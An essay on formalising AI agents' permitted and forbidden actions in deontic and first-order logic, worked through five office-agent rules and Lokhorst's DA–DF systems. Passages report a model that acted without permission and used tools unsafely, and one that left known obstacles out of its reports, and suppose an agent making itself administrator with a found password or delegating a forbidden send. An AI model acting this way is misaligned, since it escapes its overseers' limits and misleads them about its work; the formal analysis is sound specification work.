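# Expressing permitted and prohibited actions of AI agents with deontic logic over events

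## What does it mean to permit or forbid a type of event?

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians use it to work out what follows from a set of rules, such as whether two duties conflict or whether a general prohibition covers a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out that morality, law, business organisation and security systems all involve these notions.

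An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions to carry out a task, such as reading files, sending e-mails or renting servers. Developers now build most agents on large language models that can call functions, known as tools. Anyone who deploys an agent will want to set rules in advance for what it may and may not do. These rules must cover types of action, because nobody yet knows which particular actions the agent will take. One way to write them is to label types of events "obligatory", "permitted" or "forbidden" in a formal language precise enough for a program to check.

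### An office agent under five rules

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its documents, its customer database, an e-mail account, a software installer and an account with a cloud provider. The company sets five rules:

- R1: The agent may read public documents.
- R2: The agent must not delete a customer record unless someone has approved the deletion of that record.
- R3: The agent must notify the security officer within 60 minutes of installing software.
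- R4: The agent must not send confidential data outside the company, and if it does send any, the data must be encrypted.
- R5: The agent's rented servers must not cost more than 100 dollars a day.

Such rules matter now because companies are giving agents longer tasks with less supervision, and the agents do not reliably stay within their permissions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model during the tests went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use external tools when doing so could be unsafe.

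OpenAI's term for this fault was "scope authorization". Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in an interview that appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model should stay within its scope but should not become lazy about a task as soon as it meets friction. A rule that forbids too much can therefore also be a problem, because it can lead the model to give up too easily.

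OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). In safety documentation quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model about level with the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. On 3 December OpenAI described how it tests for such faults. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, its fixed tests cover whether an agent acts without permission, discloses confidential information or exceeds its rights. To score an agent on those points, a tester needs a statement of what the agent was permitted to do. R2 and R4 are small examples of such a statement.

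### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The benchmark system in the field is standard deontic logic. It starts from ordinary sentences, here written p and q, and adds a symbol O for "it is obligatory that". With ¬ for "not", → for "if ... then" and ↔ for "if and only if", its core fits in four lines:

- O p: it is obligatory that p.
- P p ↔ ¬O¬p: p is permitted if and only if its negation is not obligatory.
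- F p ↔ O¬p: p is forbidden if and only if its negation is obligatory.
- O p → P p: whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

Let p be "the agent deletes customer record 4471". Then F p means that the agent must not delete the record, and P p means that it has no duty to refrain. A sentence is optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory. Every sentence is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden.

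That division depends on the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Given the definition of P, this principle rules out conflicting duties, so O p and O¬p cannot both hold. Real rules sometimes do conflict. Suppose that the security officer works for an outside contractor, and that the notice R3 requires must include a list of installed software that the company treats as confidential. R3 then makes it obligatory to send the list, and R4 makes it obligatory not to. In standard deontic logic these two duties form a contradiction. Since every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic, one could then derive that the agent may delete the whole customer database.

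Besides the laws of ordinary propositional logic, the full system has two more principles. If an implication and its first part are both obligatory, so is its second part: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). And if p is a theorem, so is O p. The second principle looks odd because it makes every logical truth obligatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few logicians have defended it on its merits; it is mostly a convenience that places the system in a well-studied family of logics.

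The two principles do some useful work together. Suppose that p and q are provably equivalent. Then p → q is a theorem, so O(p → q) is one too, and O p → O q follows. The same steps in the other direction give O q → O p. Equivalent sentences are therefore obligatory together or not at all, and this is what allows a logician to start from permission instead of obligation:

1. p ↔ ¬¬p is a theorem of ordinary logic.
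2. Hence O p ↔ O¬¬p, because equivalent sentences are obligatory together.
3. By the definition of P, P¬p is the same as ¬O¬¬p.
4. Hence O p ↔ ¬P¬p: a thing is obligatory exactly when its omission is not permitted.

Step 4 could have defined obligation, with P as the basic symbol. So someone writing a rule book in this logic needs only one of the three notions and can derive the other two.

Logicians usually interpret these symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. A world is acceptable relative to a given world if it contains no violation of the obligations in force in the given world, and the system assumes at least one acceptable world always exists. A sentence is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it holds in some of them and forbidden if it holds in none. The permission in R1 therefore guarantees only that the agent reads a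 public document in at least one acceptable world, but the company presumably meant that the agent could read any public document.

If p is necessary, then p is true. The system deliberately leaves out the corresponding principle for obligation, because agents break rules, and so p can be obligatory but false. Likewise, the fact that something happened does not make it permitted. A formal rule for an AI agent classifies conduct as compliant or not but, unlike a physical law or a locked door, does not itself prevent violations.

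### Acts or propositions

In the four lines above, O stands in front of a sentence, so what is obligatory is a proposition, something that can be true or false. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally had already built a deontic logic on propositions in 1926, but his system had a serious flaw because it made what ought to be equivalent to what is the case. The flaw came from his particular axioms, since later systems also use propositions and avoid it.

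Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher whose 1951 paper established deontic logic as a discipline, applied the deontic notions to acts instead. By "act" he meant a kind of act, such as theft, not an individual theft. On this reading, O attaches to the name of an act to form a sentence, as in O(notifying the security officer). This is close to how people write rules, mostly as instructions to do or not do something.

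Applying O to the names of acts also brings complications. The words "not", "and" and "or" normally apply to sentences, but here they must apply to the names of acts. "Deleting or copying" is easy to accept as an act, but "not deleting" is harder. An agent that spends the afternoon reading public documents has not deleted anything, but it is unclear whether it has performed one continuous act of not deleting, many such acts, or none. O also cannot apply to its own output, because O(notifying) is a sentence rather than the name of an act. The propositional reading allows such nesting, as in O(O p → p), which means roughly that obligations ought to be fulfilled.

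Logicians soon returned to propositions, and von Wright joined them. The possible-worlds account was simple and elegant, and it let them use results already proved about the logic of necessity. But the return also had a drawback, which shows in the difference between an ought-to-do and an ought-to-be. An ought-to-do is a duty to perform an action and always belongs to somebody, while an ought-to-be is a duty that some state of affairs hold and may belong to nobody in particular.

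The difference affects what the office agent might do. Suppose the company had replaced R2 with "customer records ought to remain in the database unless someone has approved their deletion", and a human colleague began to delete record 4471 without approval. Under the original R2, the agent would have no duty to act, because R2 covers only its own deletions. Under the replacement, an agent could reasonably conclude that it should block the colleague, lock the database or restore the record from a backup. Some companies might want that, but a company worried about agents exceeding their scope probably would not, and should write its rule as an ought-to-do.

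If p is the proposition "the agent deletes record 4471", then F p adequately expresses a prohibition on one agent deleting one record. This approach is less satisfactory when a rule has to cover actions in general, because the form of p doesn't show who acts, what the action is or which record it affects.

### Kinds of events and dated events

An event type is a kind of event, such as deleting a customer record, that can happen many times or never. An event token is one dated occurrence of a type, such as the deletion of record 4471 at 14:05 last Tuesday. "Deleting a customer record" is a broad type, and "deleting record 4471" is a narrow one, which could happen again if someone restored the record.

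Rules written in advance apply to types of event, while judgements after the fact apply to tokens, as when an auditor finds that Tuesday's deletion broke R2. On the natural reading, forbidding a type makes every token of that type a violation. Permission is less obvious. Permitting a type might mean that every token of it is acceptable, or only that no token is a violation merely because it is of that type.

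The choice matters because one token usually belongs to several types at once. When the agent sends an e-mail, it may be notifying the security officer, sending a message and disclosing confidential data. The agent may also read a public document by renting a server that takes the day's bill to 130 dollars. The reading falls under R1, and the rental leads to a breach of R5. Few people would think R1 excuses the bill, which suggests that the company did not mean to declare every way of reading a public document acceptable.

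### Objects, histories and changing facts

First-order logic is the standard formal language for general statements about objects. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is at least one"). "Every customer record has an owner" becomes ∀r (Record(r) → ∃c Owns(c, r)). Propositional logic would need a separate letter for each record, including each one added later.

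The variable r also makes R2 precise. The rule requires approval for deleting *that* record, so a manager's approval for record 4471 does not permit deleting record 4472. A formula can express this by using the same variable in the part about deletion and the part about approval. In first-order logic, however, quantifiers range only over objects, so general statements about event-types require treating the types as objects and "permitted" and "forbidden" as predicates of them. This returns to von Wright's 1951 choice to apply permission to acts, though he did not use first-order logic to do so.

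R2 also depends on the past, since someone must *have approved* the deletion. The language needs situations to represent this. A situation, as the computer scientist Ray Reiter defined it, is the history of the actions performed so far, starting from an initial situation called S0 in which nobody has acted yet. John McCarthy introduced situations to artificial intelligence in 1963, and first used the word for a complete state of the world at an instant. A fluent is a property whose truth can change from one situation to the next. For example, "the deletion of record 4471 has approval" is a fluent that may be false in S0 and true once a manager has approved the deletion.

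Whether an agent has broken R2 can depend on the history of events, not just the final state. Suppose that in one case a manager approves the deletion of record 4471 and the agent then deletes it, and in a second case the agent deletes the record an hour before the manager approves the deletion. Both sequences can end in the same state, with the record gone and an approval on file, but they are different situations in Reiter's sense, and the agent broke R2 only in the second. An auditor who saw only the final state, without dates or a log, could not tell which sequence had occurred.

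Each of the five rules requires something different from a language built from these parts. R1 is a permission, so the agent cannot violate it, and it matters only for what it implies about other rules and about refusals. To express R2, the language must link a deletion to an earlier approval of the same record. A breach of R3 is the absence of an event, so there is no event token for a predicate to apply to. The second half of R4 applies only when the agent has already broken the first half. R5 limits a total that keeps rising while the agent does nothing. For example, a server rented on Monday morning may push the total past 100 dollars that evening, when no action takes place.

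Adding vocabulary can meet some of these demands, but each addition gives the rule-writer more to specify and the checking program more to establish. The question is therefore which of R1 to R5 a first-order language of permitted and forbidden event-types can express, and how much specification and checking that requires.

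## How can permission and prohibition be written in first-order logic?

In first-order logic, predicates apply to names of things, not to sentences, so treating "permitted" and "forbidden" as predicates requires names for events. Lokhorst (1996), in *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic*, supplies these names in six systems, DA to DF, each richer than the one before. DA is easy to run on a computer but can be used to prove very little about duties. By DE, the systems recover standard deontic logic, along with its difficulties.

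### Names for events

A sentence such as "Job is poor" describes a fact, and a noun phrase such as "Job's poverty" names it. DA uses predicates for the sentences and functions for the names. A function takes one thing and yields another. For example, "the owner of" takes a knife and yields a person. Predicates begin with a capital letter and functions with a lowercase one.

DA has two sorts of thing: objects, which include agents, and events, which for Lokhorst include processes and lasting states. It gives a few symbols a special meaning:

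- Forb(e), Obl(e), Perm(e), Waiv(e): the event e is forbidden, obligatory, permitted or waived, where "waived" means "not obligatory".
- Eff(a, e): the agent a brings about e. This is a sentence.
- eff(a, e): a's bringing about of e. This is a name.

Let empl(copier) name the use of the office copier. Then Eff(a, empl(copier)) is the sentence "a uses the copier", which is true or false. The lowercase eff(a, empl(copier)) is the noun phrase "a's use of the copier", so a deontic predicate such as Perm can apply to it. Perm(eff(a, empl(copier))) means that a may use the copier.

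Two of the office agent's rules go straight into this notation. Let reading(d) name the reading of document d, and sending(d, y) the sending of d to y:

- R1: ∀d (Public(d) → Perm(eff(agent, reading(d))))
- R4, plain prohibition: ∀d ∀y ((Conf(d) ∧ Outside(y)) → Forb(eff(agent, sending(d, y))))

The formula for R1 gives a separate permission for each public document. That is closer to what the company meant than the possible-worlds reading of R1. The formula for R4 yields particular prohibitions by ordinary first-order reasoning:

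1. ∀d ∀y ((Conf(d) ∧ Outside(y)) → Forb(eff(agent, sending(d, y)))) is the rule.
2. Conf(salaries) ∧ Outside(rossi): the salary file is confidential, and Rossi is outside the company.
3. Hence Forb(eff(agent, sending(salaries, rossi))).

DA proves little beyond this. Its axioms are those of ordinary first-order logic, so none of them links the four deontic predicates. If someone added Perm(eff(agent, sending(salaries, rossi))) to the rule book, no contradiction would follow, and a checking program would report that the same act was both permitted and forbidden. This also has an advantage, because DA, unlike standard deontic logic, does not break down when duties conflict.

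### Permission to permit

Von Wright gave up applying deontic predicates to acts because he could not see how such a predicate could apply to its own output, as rules about rules require. Lokhorst solves this with four more functions, forb, obl, perm and waiv, which name the fact that something is forbidden, obligatory and so on. "A may permit B to use the copier" then takes five steps:

1. empl(copier) names the use of the copier.
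2. eff(b, empl(copier)) names B's use of it.
3. perm(eff(b, empl(copier))) names B's having permission to use it.
4. eff(a, perm(eff(b, empl(copier)))) names A's giving B that permission.
5. Perm(eff(a, perm(eff(b, empl(copier))))) is the sentence "A may permit B to use the copier".

Only the outermost symbol is a predicate, and everything inside it is a name. The same construction works at any depth. Lokhorst writes [φ]* for the name that corresponds to the sentence φ, and defines O(φ) as Obl([φ]*) and P(φ) as Perm([φ]*), so that rule-writers don't have to build names by hand. The formulas look just like those of standard deontic logic, but they abbreviate first-order formulas.

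R2 needs a nested rule of this kind, because somebody must have the power to approve deletions. If the company gives managers that power, it can write:

∀m ∀r (Manager(m) → Perm(eff(m, perm(eff(agent, deletion(r))))))

However, DA cannot derive that the agent has permission once a manager has given it. No axiom of DA connects the name perm(e) to the sentence Perm(e), even though their English readings match.

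The idea for these systems came from DX, a working expert system that Ronald M. Lee described in 1992. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from stored rules. Lee wrote DX in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. One of its rules is "permit(X: permit(Y: use-copier)) if chair(X)". Lokhorst looked for the logic behind DX and concluded that DX implements the part of DA that consists of Horn clauses. A Horn clause has the form "if A and B, then C", with any number of conditions, and every part of it is a simple positive statement. Both rules above have this form.

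DX attaches its deontic words only to an agent paired with a condition, so every rule in it is an ought-to-do. DA also accepts an ought-to-be such as Forb(loss(r)), which forbids the loss of record r without mentioning an agent. Unlike DX, DA can also express one agent making another do something, as in Forb(eff(agent, eff(b, sending(d, y)))). A company would want that formula if its agent could hand work to other agents, because the agent could otherwise get around R4 by having a second agent send the file.

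### From single events to types

DA cannot combine events, so it cannot express "doing this or that", "not doing this" or "doing this upon doing that". DB adds the missing operations, as Krister Segerberg did in a 1982 logic of action. For any event terms s and t, −t is the complement of t ("not t"), s ⊓ t is "s and t", and s ⊔ t is "s or t". The constants 0 and 1 name the impossible and the necessary event. These operations obey the laws of Boolean algebra, which are also the laws of "not", "and" and "or" for sentences and of complement, intersection and union for sets.

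The change also affects what the terms stand for. In DA, eff(agent, sending(salaries, rossi)) names a single event. In DB, one can take it to name an event type, the set of all possible events in which the agent sends that file to Rossi. The set has to include possible events as well as actual ones. Otherwise, in a week when nobody deleted or leaked anything, deleting and leaking would be the same empty set, and a rule could not forbid one without forbidding the other.

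Types can also distinguish between two descriptions of the same event. For example, one e-mail may both notify the security officer and disclose confidential data. If two DA terms named that one event, a duty to perform it as a notification would also be a duty to perform it as a disclosure. In DB, notifications and disclosures are different sets that overlap, so a duty can apply to one and not the other.

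With complements available, a single deontic predicate is enough, as in standard deontic logic:

- Forb(t) means Obl(−t).
- Perm(t) means ¬Forb(t).
- Waiv(t) means ¬Obl(t).

The consequent of R4 becomes Obl(−eff(agent, sending(d, y))), a duty not to send. The consequent of R1 becomes ¬Obl(−eff(agent, reading(d))), which means only that the agent has no duty not to read. DB can also express part of R3. Let install(s) name the installation of program s, and notice(s) the notification of the security officer about it. Then Obl(−eff(agent, install(s)) ⊔ eff(agent, notice(s))) means that the agent must either not install s or notify the officer. This formula still omits the 60 minutes, and it remains open whether "not installing" is something an agent does.

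### Back to standard deontic logic

Lokhorst then adds axioms until standard deontic logic reappears. Besides matching equations for the functions, which keep the names in step with the sentences, the additions are:

- DC: Obl(1), and Obl(s ⊓ t) ↔ (Obl(s) ∧ Obl(t)), with the same two axioms for Eff.
- DD: φ ↔ Occ([φ]*), where Occ(t) means that t occurs.
- DE: ¬Obl(0), and Eff(a, t) → Occ(t).

In DC, two separate duties entail a single duty to do both, and the reverse also holds. For example, an agent that has a duty to encrypt a file and a duty to log the transfer also has a duty to do both. DC also makes every logical truth obligatory, and its axioms for Eff imply that every agent brings about every logical truth. Ross's paradox also arises in DC, with the odd result that a duty to notify the officer entails a duty to notify the officer or delete the database.

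DD and DE supply the missing link in the case of the manager:

1. Eff(manager, perm(eff(agent, deletion(4471)))): the manager gives the agent permission to delete record 4471.
2. Hence Occ(perm(eff(agent, deletion(4471)))), because by DE whatever someone brings about occurs.
3. Hence Perm(eff(agent, deletion(4471))), because DD connects the name with the sentence.

Step 1 is true only if the manager succeeds in giving the permission. An e-mail from a stranger telling the agent that it may delete the record does not create a permission, so the derivation cannot begin.

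The axiom ¬Obl(0) makes conflicting duties a problem again. Let t stand for sending the confidential software list. If R3 requires the agent to send the list and R4 forbids it, then Obl(t) and Obl(−t) both hold. DC combines them into Obl(t ⊓ −t), which is Obl(0) and so contradicts the axiom in DE. Lokhorst proves that DE has exactly the same theorems as standard deontic logic with quantifiers, for formulas that belong to both languages. He proves the same for a logic of action by Brian Chellas.

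The idea that terms name sets of events becomes hard to maintain when the series returns to standard deontic logic. Given the axioms of DD, −t occurs exactly when t does not. If t were the set of deletions and −t the set of all other events, both would occur on a day when the agent deleted one record and read one document. DD does not allow this, so from DD onwards the members of the sets must be larger than single events, such as complete courses of events. "Deleting record 4471" then names the set of all courses of events in which the agent deletes that record. Logicians often treat a proposition similarly, as a set of possible worlds, so by the time the series reaches standard deontic logic, its terms behave like propositions even though they look like names of event types.

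DF goes one step too far. It adds an axiom by which sentences with the same truth value name the same event. Let φ be "the agent deletes record 4471", and suppose that the agent has done so:

1. φ is true, so it has the same truth value as any logical truth ⊤.
2. By DF, [φ]* = [⊤]*.
3. By DC, Obl([⊤]*).
4. Hence Obl([φ]*): the agent was obliged to delete the record.

The same steps work for every true sentence, so whatever happens is obligatory, and by ¬Obl(0) nothing else is. This flaw ruined Mally's 1926 system. Lokhorst includes DF only as a curiosity, since nobody would want so strong a system. He says that obligation in DF is not a function of truth values, but the derivation suggests that it is, because O(φ) is true exactly when φ is.

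### Duties that leave a choice

No system in the series can put a quantifier inside an obligation, because [φ]* is undefined when φ contains one. Lokhorst illustrates this limit with the sentence "everybody ought to love somebody someday", which standard deontic logic with quantifiers can express as ∀x O(∃y ∃d Loves(x, y, d)). Moving ∃y and ∃d in front of the O changes the meaning, because each person would then have a duty to love some particular person on some particular day.

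R3 has the same form, since the agent must notify the officer at *some* minute within the 60. If the quantifier stood outside, notification would be compulsory at one particular minute. Universal prohibitions such as R4 avoid the problem because forbidding the agent to send any confidential file to anybody outside means forbidding each such sending, so the quantifiers can stay in front. The restriction therefore mainly affects duties that leave the agent a choice about how or when to comply.

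Lokhorst proposes a workaround for finite cases, which is to list the alternatives. Let notice(k) name the officer's being notified in the k-th minute after the installation. The duty becomes:

Obl(eff(agent, notice(1)) ⊔ eff(agent, notice(2)) ⊔ ... ⊔ eff(agent, notice(60)))

He considers it realistic to assume that people and days are finite in number, and for R3 the list is short enough. The list grows quickly when there are several choices. In a company of 5,000 people, a duty to tell some colleague within the hour has 300,000 alternatives, one for each colleague and minute, and someone must revise the formula with every new hire. A main reason for using first-order logic was to avoid such lists.

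The later systems in the series are also harder to compute with. Horn clauses run easily in Prolog, but DB adds identity and complement, and Lokhorst warns that complement is as troublesome for a program as ordinary negation. R1 illustrates the problem, because DB treats a permission as the absence of a duty. To establish a permission, a program must prove that a duty is absent, but Horn clauses have only positive conclusions. Lokhorst concedes that DE has lost the advantages of DA and is about as hard to implement as the modal logics it was meant to replace.

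### Do equivalent sentences name the same event?

The approach depends on turning sentences into names for events, and there is a well-known argument that this cannot work. In *The Logical Form of Action Sentences*, Davidson (1967) directed it at Hans Reichenbach, who in 1947 had analysed "Amundsen flew to the North Pole" as stating that a certain event took place. In Davidson's wording of this analysis, the sentence means that there is an x that consists in the fact that Amundsen flew to the North Pole.

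The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, so a flight to one is a flight to the other. Davidson infers that swapping two names of the same thing inside the "fact that" clause should not change which event it picks out. He adds that logically equivalent sentences should pick out the same event. Now let S be "the agent reads the price list" and R be "the agent deletes record 4471", and suppose both are true:

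1. S is logically equivalent to "{y : y = y and S} = {y : y = y}". The class on the right contains everything. The class on the left contains everything if S is true and nothing if S is false. So this identity and S pick out the same event.
2. Since S and R are both true, {y : y = y and S} and {y : y = y and R} are the same class.
3. Swapping one name of that class for the other, "{y : y = y and R} = {y : y = y}" also picks out the same event as S.
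4. By the reasoning of step 1, that sentence is logically equivalent to R. So R and S pick out the same event.

All events that occur would then be one event, and permission to read the price list would be permission to delete the record.

Lokhorst calls this criticism "completely unjustified". He points out that in DB two sentences name the same event if the system can *prove* them equivalent, but not merely because both are true. This is correct, but it does not identify which step of Davidson's argument fails, since that argument also starts from logical equivalence and reaches sameness of truth value only at the end. The argument fails in DB because the vocabulary is too small to express step 1. DB has no names for classes, and Lokhorst leaves [φ]* undefined when φ is an identity statement. His reply therefore works for DB as it stands, but it does not guarantee that a richer language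 would avoid the problem.

Pfeifer, in *A Short Vindication of Reichenbach's "Event-Splitting"*, defends Reichenbach differently. He argues that the words inside Reichenbach's brackets look like a sentence but are only part of a longer predicate. They have no truth value of their own, so they are not equivalent to anything. To replace "the Morning Star" with "the Evening Star", one converts "a flight to the Morning Star took place" into "I flew to the Morning Star", swaps the names there, and converts back. This works for events that have taken place, but it helps little with duties, because a duty can concern an event that never happens, and then there is no true sentence in which to swap the names.

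Davidson's own solution avoids names built from sentences by giving each verb of action an extra place for an event. "Shem kicked Shaun" becomes ∃x Kicked(Shem, Shaun, x), meaning that there is an event x that was a kicking of Shaun by Shem. Further details become separate conditions on x, such as To(the Evening Star, x). This suits prohibitions, because a rule that counts every sending as a violation also covers sending by e-mail, at night or in encrypted form. But x ranges over dated events, so the method is better suited to auditing past actions than to expressing a duty that nobody has yet carried out.

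### Knowledge and substitution

DB allows the identity sign only between events. A rule book also needs it between objects, for instance to record that the security officer is Ms Khan. In first-order logic, once two names stand for the same object, either can replace the other anywhere, including inside the name of an event. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show what goes wrong if one treats knowledge in this way. Their detective, a, knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but not that the killer is Moe:

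1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))): a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)): a does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife): Moe does own the knife.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), by substitution from 1 and 3.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

All three premises can be true together, so the mistake is treating K as an ordinary predicate. The same mistake could affect a rule that forbade the office agent from *knowingly* sending confidential data. Suppose the agent knows that the file the lawyers locked is confidential, but doesn't know that draft7 is that file. If it sends draft7, a first-order checker would wrongly infer that it knew draft7 was confidential.

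Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore use modal operators, which attach to sentences, for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Their deontic cognitive event calculus adds these operators to the event calculus, a first-order theory of which events happen and what holds at each time. In it the plain prohibition in R4 could read:

∀d ∀y ∀t O(agent, t, Conf(d) ∧ Outside(y), ¬happens(action(agent, send(d, y)), t))

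The term send(d, y) is a type of action, and action(agent, send(d, y)) combines it with an agent, much as eff does in DA. The third place of O holds the condition under which the duty applies, and the last place holds what the agent must see to. Because O attaches to a sentence, that sentence can contain a quantifier. In their simulation of a runaway trolley, the agent has a duty that there be no moment at which either of two people is dead. This is an ought-to-be, which goes beyond the grammar in their appendix, where the last place can say only that an action happens or doesn't happen.

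They need intentions because the doctrine of double effect allows an action with good effects to cause harm as a side effect, but not harm that the agent intends. Even Davidson, who wanted first-order logic for actions, thought that an expression for intention could not permit free substitution. Oedipus was the slayer of Laius and intentionally sought the slayer of Laius, but he did not intentionally seek himself.

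*Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) describes two ways to reduce modal logic to first-order logic. Treating the modal operators as predicates is fast but leads to contradictions like the one above. Encoding the whole proof system inside first-order logic is accurate but "excruciatingly slow". First-order logic is therefore strong enough in principle to express modal logic, and the dispute is about whether the simpler predicate encoding is safe.

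Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover replaces every modal formula with a single letter before it calls a first-order prover. "A knows that Moe is the killer" and "A knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" become two unrelated letters, so the prover can't turn one into the other by substituting "the owner of the knife" for "Moe". In the 2017 simulations, checking that the action was not forbidden and that the agent's intentions were acceptable took a total of 0.57 seconds for two trolley cases, each with fewer than 40 formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems eventually, because no program can decide every question of first-order logic.

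### Does obligation work like knowledge?

The argument about Moe concerns knowledge, but obligation seems to behave differently. If the agent must notify the security officer, and the security officer is Ms Khan, then the agent must notify Ms Khan, whether or not it knows who she is. Parent and Pichler (2025), in *Extensionality vs Intensionality*, defend this kind of substitution, following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who wrote that "a man's obligations are his regardless of his characterizations". On this view, making obligation a first-order predicate gives the right answer, while replacing modal formulas with letters loses a valid inference unless a special rule restores it.

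In an earlier version of the work, *Perspectival obligation and extensionality in an alethic-deontic setting*, Pichler and Parent report a harder case, which a referee raised as an objection. The Pope ought to live a life of exceptional sanctity, and Jose is the Pope, but Jose ought *not* to be the Pope. It seems doubtful, then, that Jose ought to live such a life. Pichler and Parent suggested allowing substitution only where the identity is permitted. The 2025 paper drops the example as misleading because its first premise is about popes in general, not one man.

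This difficulty matters in practice for permissions. Suppose the company's rules allow the administrator to delete records, and the agent has made itself the administrator with a password it found. Substitution then gives the agent permission to delete records, as does the general rule ∀x (Administrator(x) → Perm(eff(x, deletion(r)))). The restricted principle would block the substitution but not the general rule. A rule-writer can prevent both results by making the condition stricter, for example "an administrator whom the company has appointed".

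A more serious problem is that free substitution can make everything that happens obligatory, as in DF. Parent and Pichler, building on work by Lou Goble, prove this for any logic that has the ordinary principles of first-order logic, free substitution under "ought", and two further principles. One is that whatever is necessary is obligatory. The other is inheritance: if one sentence logically implies another and the first is obligatory, so is the second. Again let φ be "the agent deletes record 4471", and suppose that it is true:

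1. Since φ is true, the number 7 is the one thing that is identical with 7 and such that φ.
2. Necessarily, the number 7 exists, so it ought to be that 7 exists.
3. By substitution, it ought to be that the one thing that is identical with 7 and such that φ exists.
4. Such a thing can exist only if φ is true. By inheritance, φ ought to be the case.

Like Davidson's argument, this one packs a sentence into the name of an object and unpacks it later. DE has inheritance, and it would have free substitution if one added identity between objects. Even then, it would avoid the argument's conclusion, because it cannot form the name "the one thing such that φ" or put a statement of existence inside an obligation. Lokhorst's answer to Davidson therefore carries over to obligation only while the language keeps these restrictions. A rule-writer who wants to say "the file that the client most recently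 marked as confidential" will be tempted to add such names. This is safe if the names are treated as abbreviations for longer formulas with quantifiers, as long as the quantifiers stay outside the obligation.

Parent and Pichler keep both the descriptive names and free substitution, and restrict inheritance instead. In their semantics, a description inside an obligation refers to whatever it fits in the actual world, even when the obligation is evaluated in the best worlds. "The leaked file ought not to have been leaked" then means that the file that was actually leaked stays secret in all the best worlds. On the usual account, the sentence would require a best world in which the leaked file is not a leaked file, which is impossible. As a result of this change, inheritance, which DC had secured on the way to standard deontic logic, no longer holds without exceptions.

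## What follows from a permission or a prohibition?

A rule names a type of event, but any action the agent takes also fits narrower descriptions. If a company forbids exporting customer data, an agent that encrypts the data before exporting it has still broken the rule. If the company permits exporting customer data, it is less clear whether the agent may export customers' medical records. A program that checks the agent's actions must give a definite answer in both cases, and its answers depend on the deontic logic it uses.

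### Broad and narrow types

Since event types in DB are sets, encrypted exports are a subset of exports. The same holds in Segerberg's logic of action, of which Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Deontic Action Logics*, give an up-to-date version. In their models some event tokens are permitted, some are forbidden, none is both, and some may be neither. A type is permitted only if all its tokens are, which makes this a strong permission. Castro and Maibaum (2014), in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies*, add a weak permission that needs only one permitted token:

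- Forb(t): every token of type t is forbidden.
- SPerm(t): every token of type t is permitted.
- WPerm(t): at least one token of type t is permitted.

If every token is either permitted or forbidden, WPerm(t) holds exactly when t as a whole is not forbidden, which is what permission means in standard deontic logic.

Forb(export) entails Forb(export ⊓ encrypted), because encrypted exports are exports. Similarly, SPerm(export) entails SPerm(export ⊓ medical), so a company that strongly permits exports also permits the export of medical records. WPerm(export) does not entail WPerm(export ⊓ medical), because the only acceptable exports might be price lists. Weak permission for a narrow type does entail weak permission for a broader one, since if some encrypted export is acceptable, then some export is.

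Logicians disagree about whether permission to do a specific action implies permission to do the more general one. Bentzen (2014), in *Action Type Deontic Logic*, thinks it does, because it would be odd to tell someone that she may invite Beth and Smilla but may not invite Beth. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994), in *Contextual Permission*, think it does not, because permission to shoot a gun while aiming in the air is not permission to shoot a gun. A company is more likely to worry about cases like the gun, since an agent that may export encrypted data should not conclude that it may export the same data unencrypted. WPerm(export) does not strictly imply this, because it leaves open which exports are acceptable. But for the same reason, the agent cannot use it to decide whether to go ahead with any particular export.

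### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a strange inference from "you must mail the letter" to "you must mail the letter or burn it". In DC, the derivation takes four steps from the premise:

1. Obl(mail): the agent must mail the letter.
2. mail = mail ⊓ (mail ⊔ burn), by the laws of Boolean algebra.
3. Hence Obl(mail ⊓ (mail ⊔ burn)), by substitution.
4. Hence Obl(mail) ∧ Obl(mail ⊔ burn), because in DC a duty to do two things is equivalent to two separate duties.
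5. Hence Obl(mail ⊔ burn).

In DB the first three lines still hold, but line 4 does not follow. Lokhorst puts no conditions on Obl in DB, so any collection of types can be the obligatory ones. Suppose mail is the only obligatory type. Since some burnings are not mailings, mail ⊔ burn is a different type, and it is not obligatory.

The derived duty does little harm on its own. An agent that burns the letter fulfils Obl(mail ⊔ burn) but breaks Obl(mail), and a program that checks every duty will detect the breach. The derived duty can become dangerous if a planner picks it from a list and carries it out in the easiest way.

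*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) denies that there is a real paradox. It uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a programmer writes down the known facts and rules. Burning would enter such a program only if somebody added a rule connecting it with mailing, and nothing in the real world justifies that rule. This is a good reason not to write the rule, but it does not help a checker built on DC, which derives the disjunction without one.

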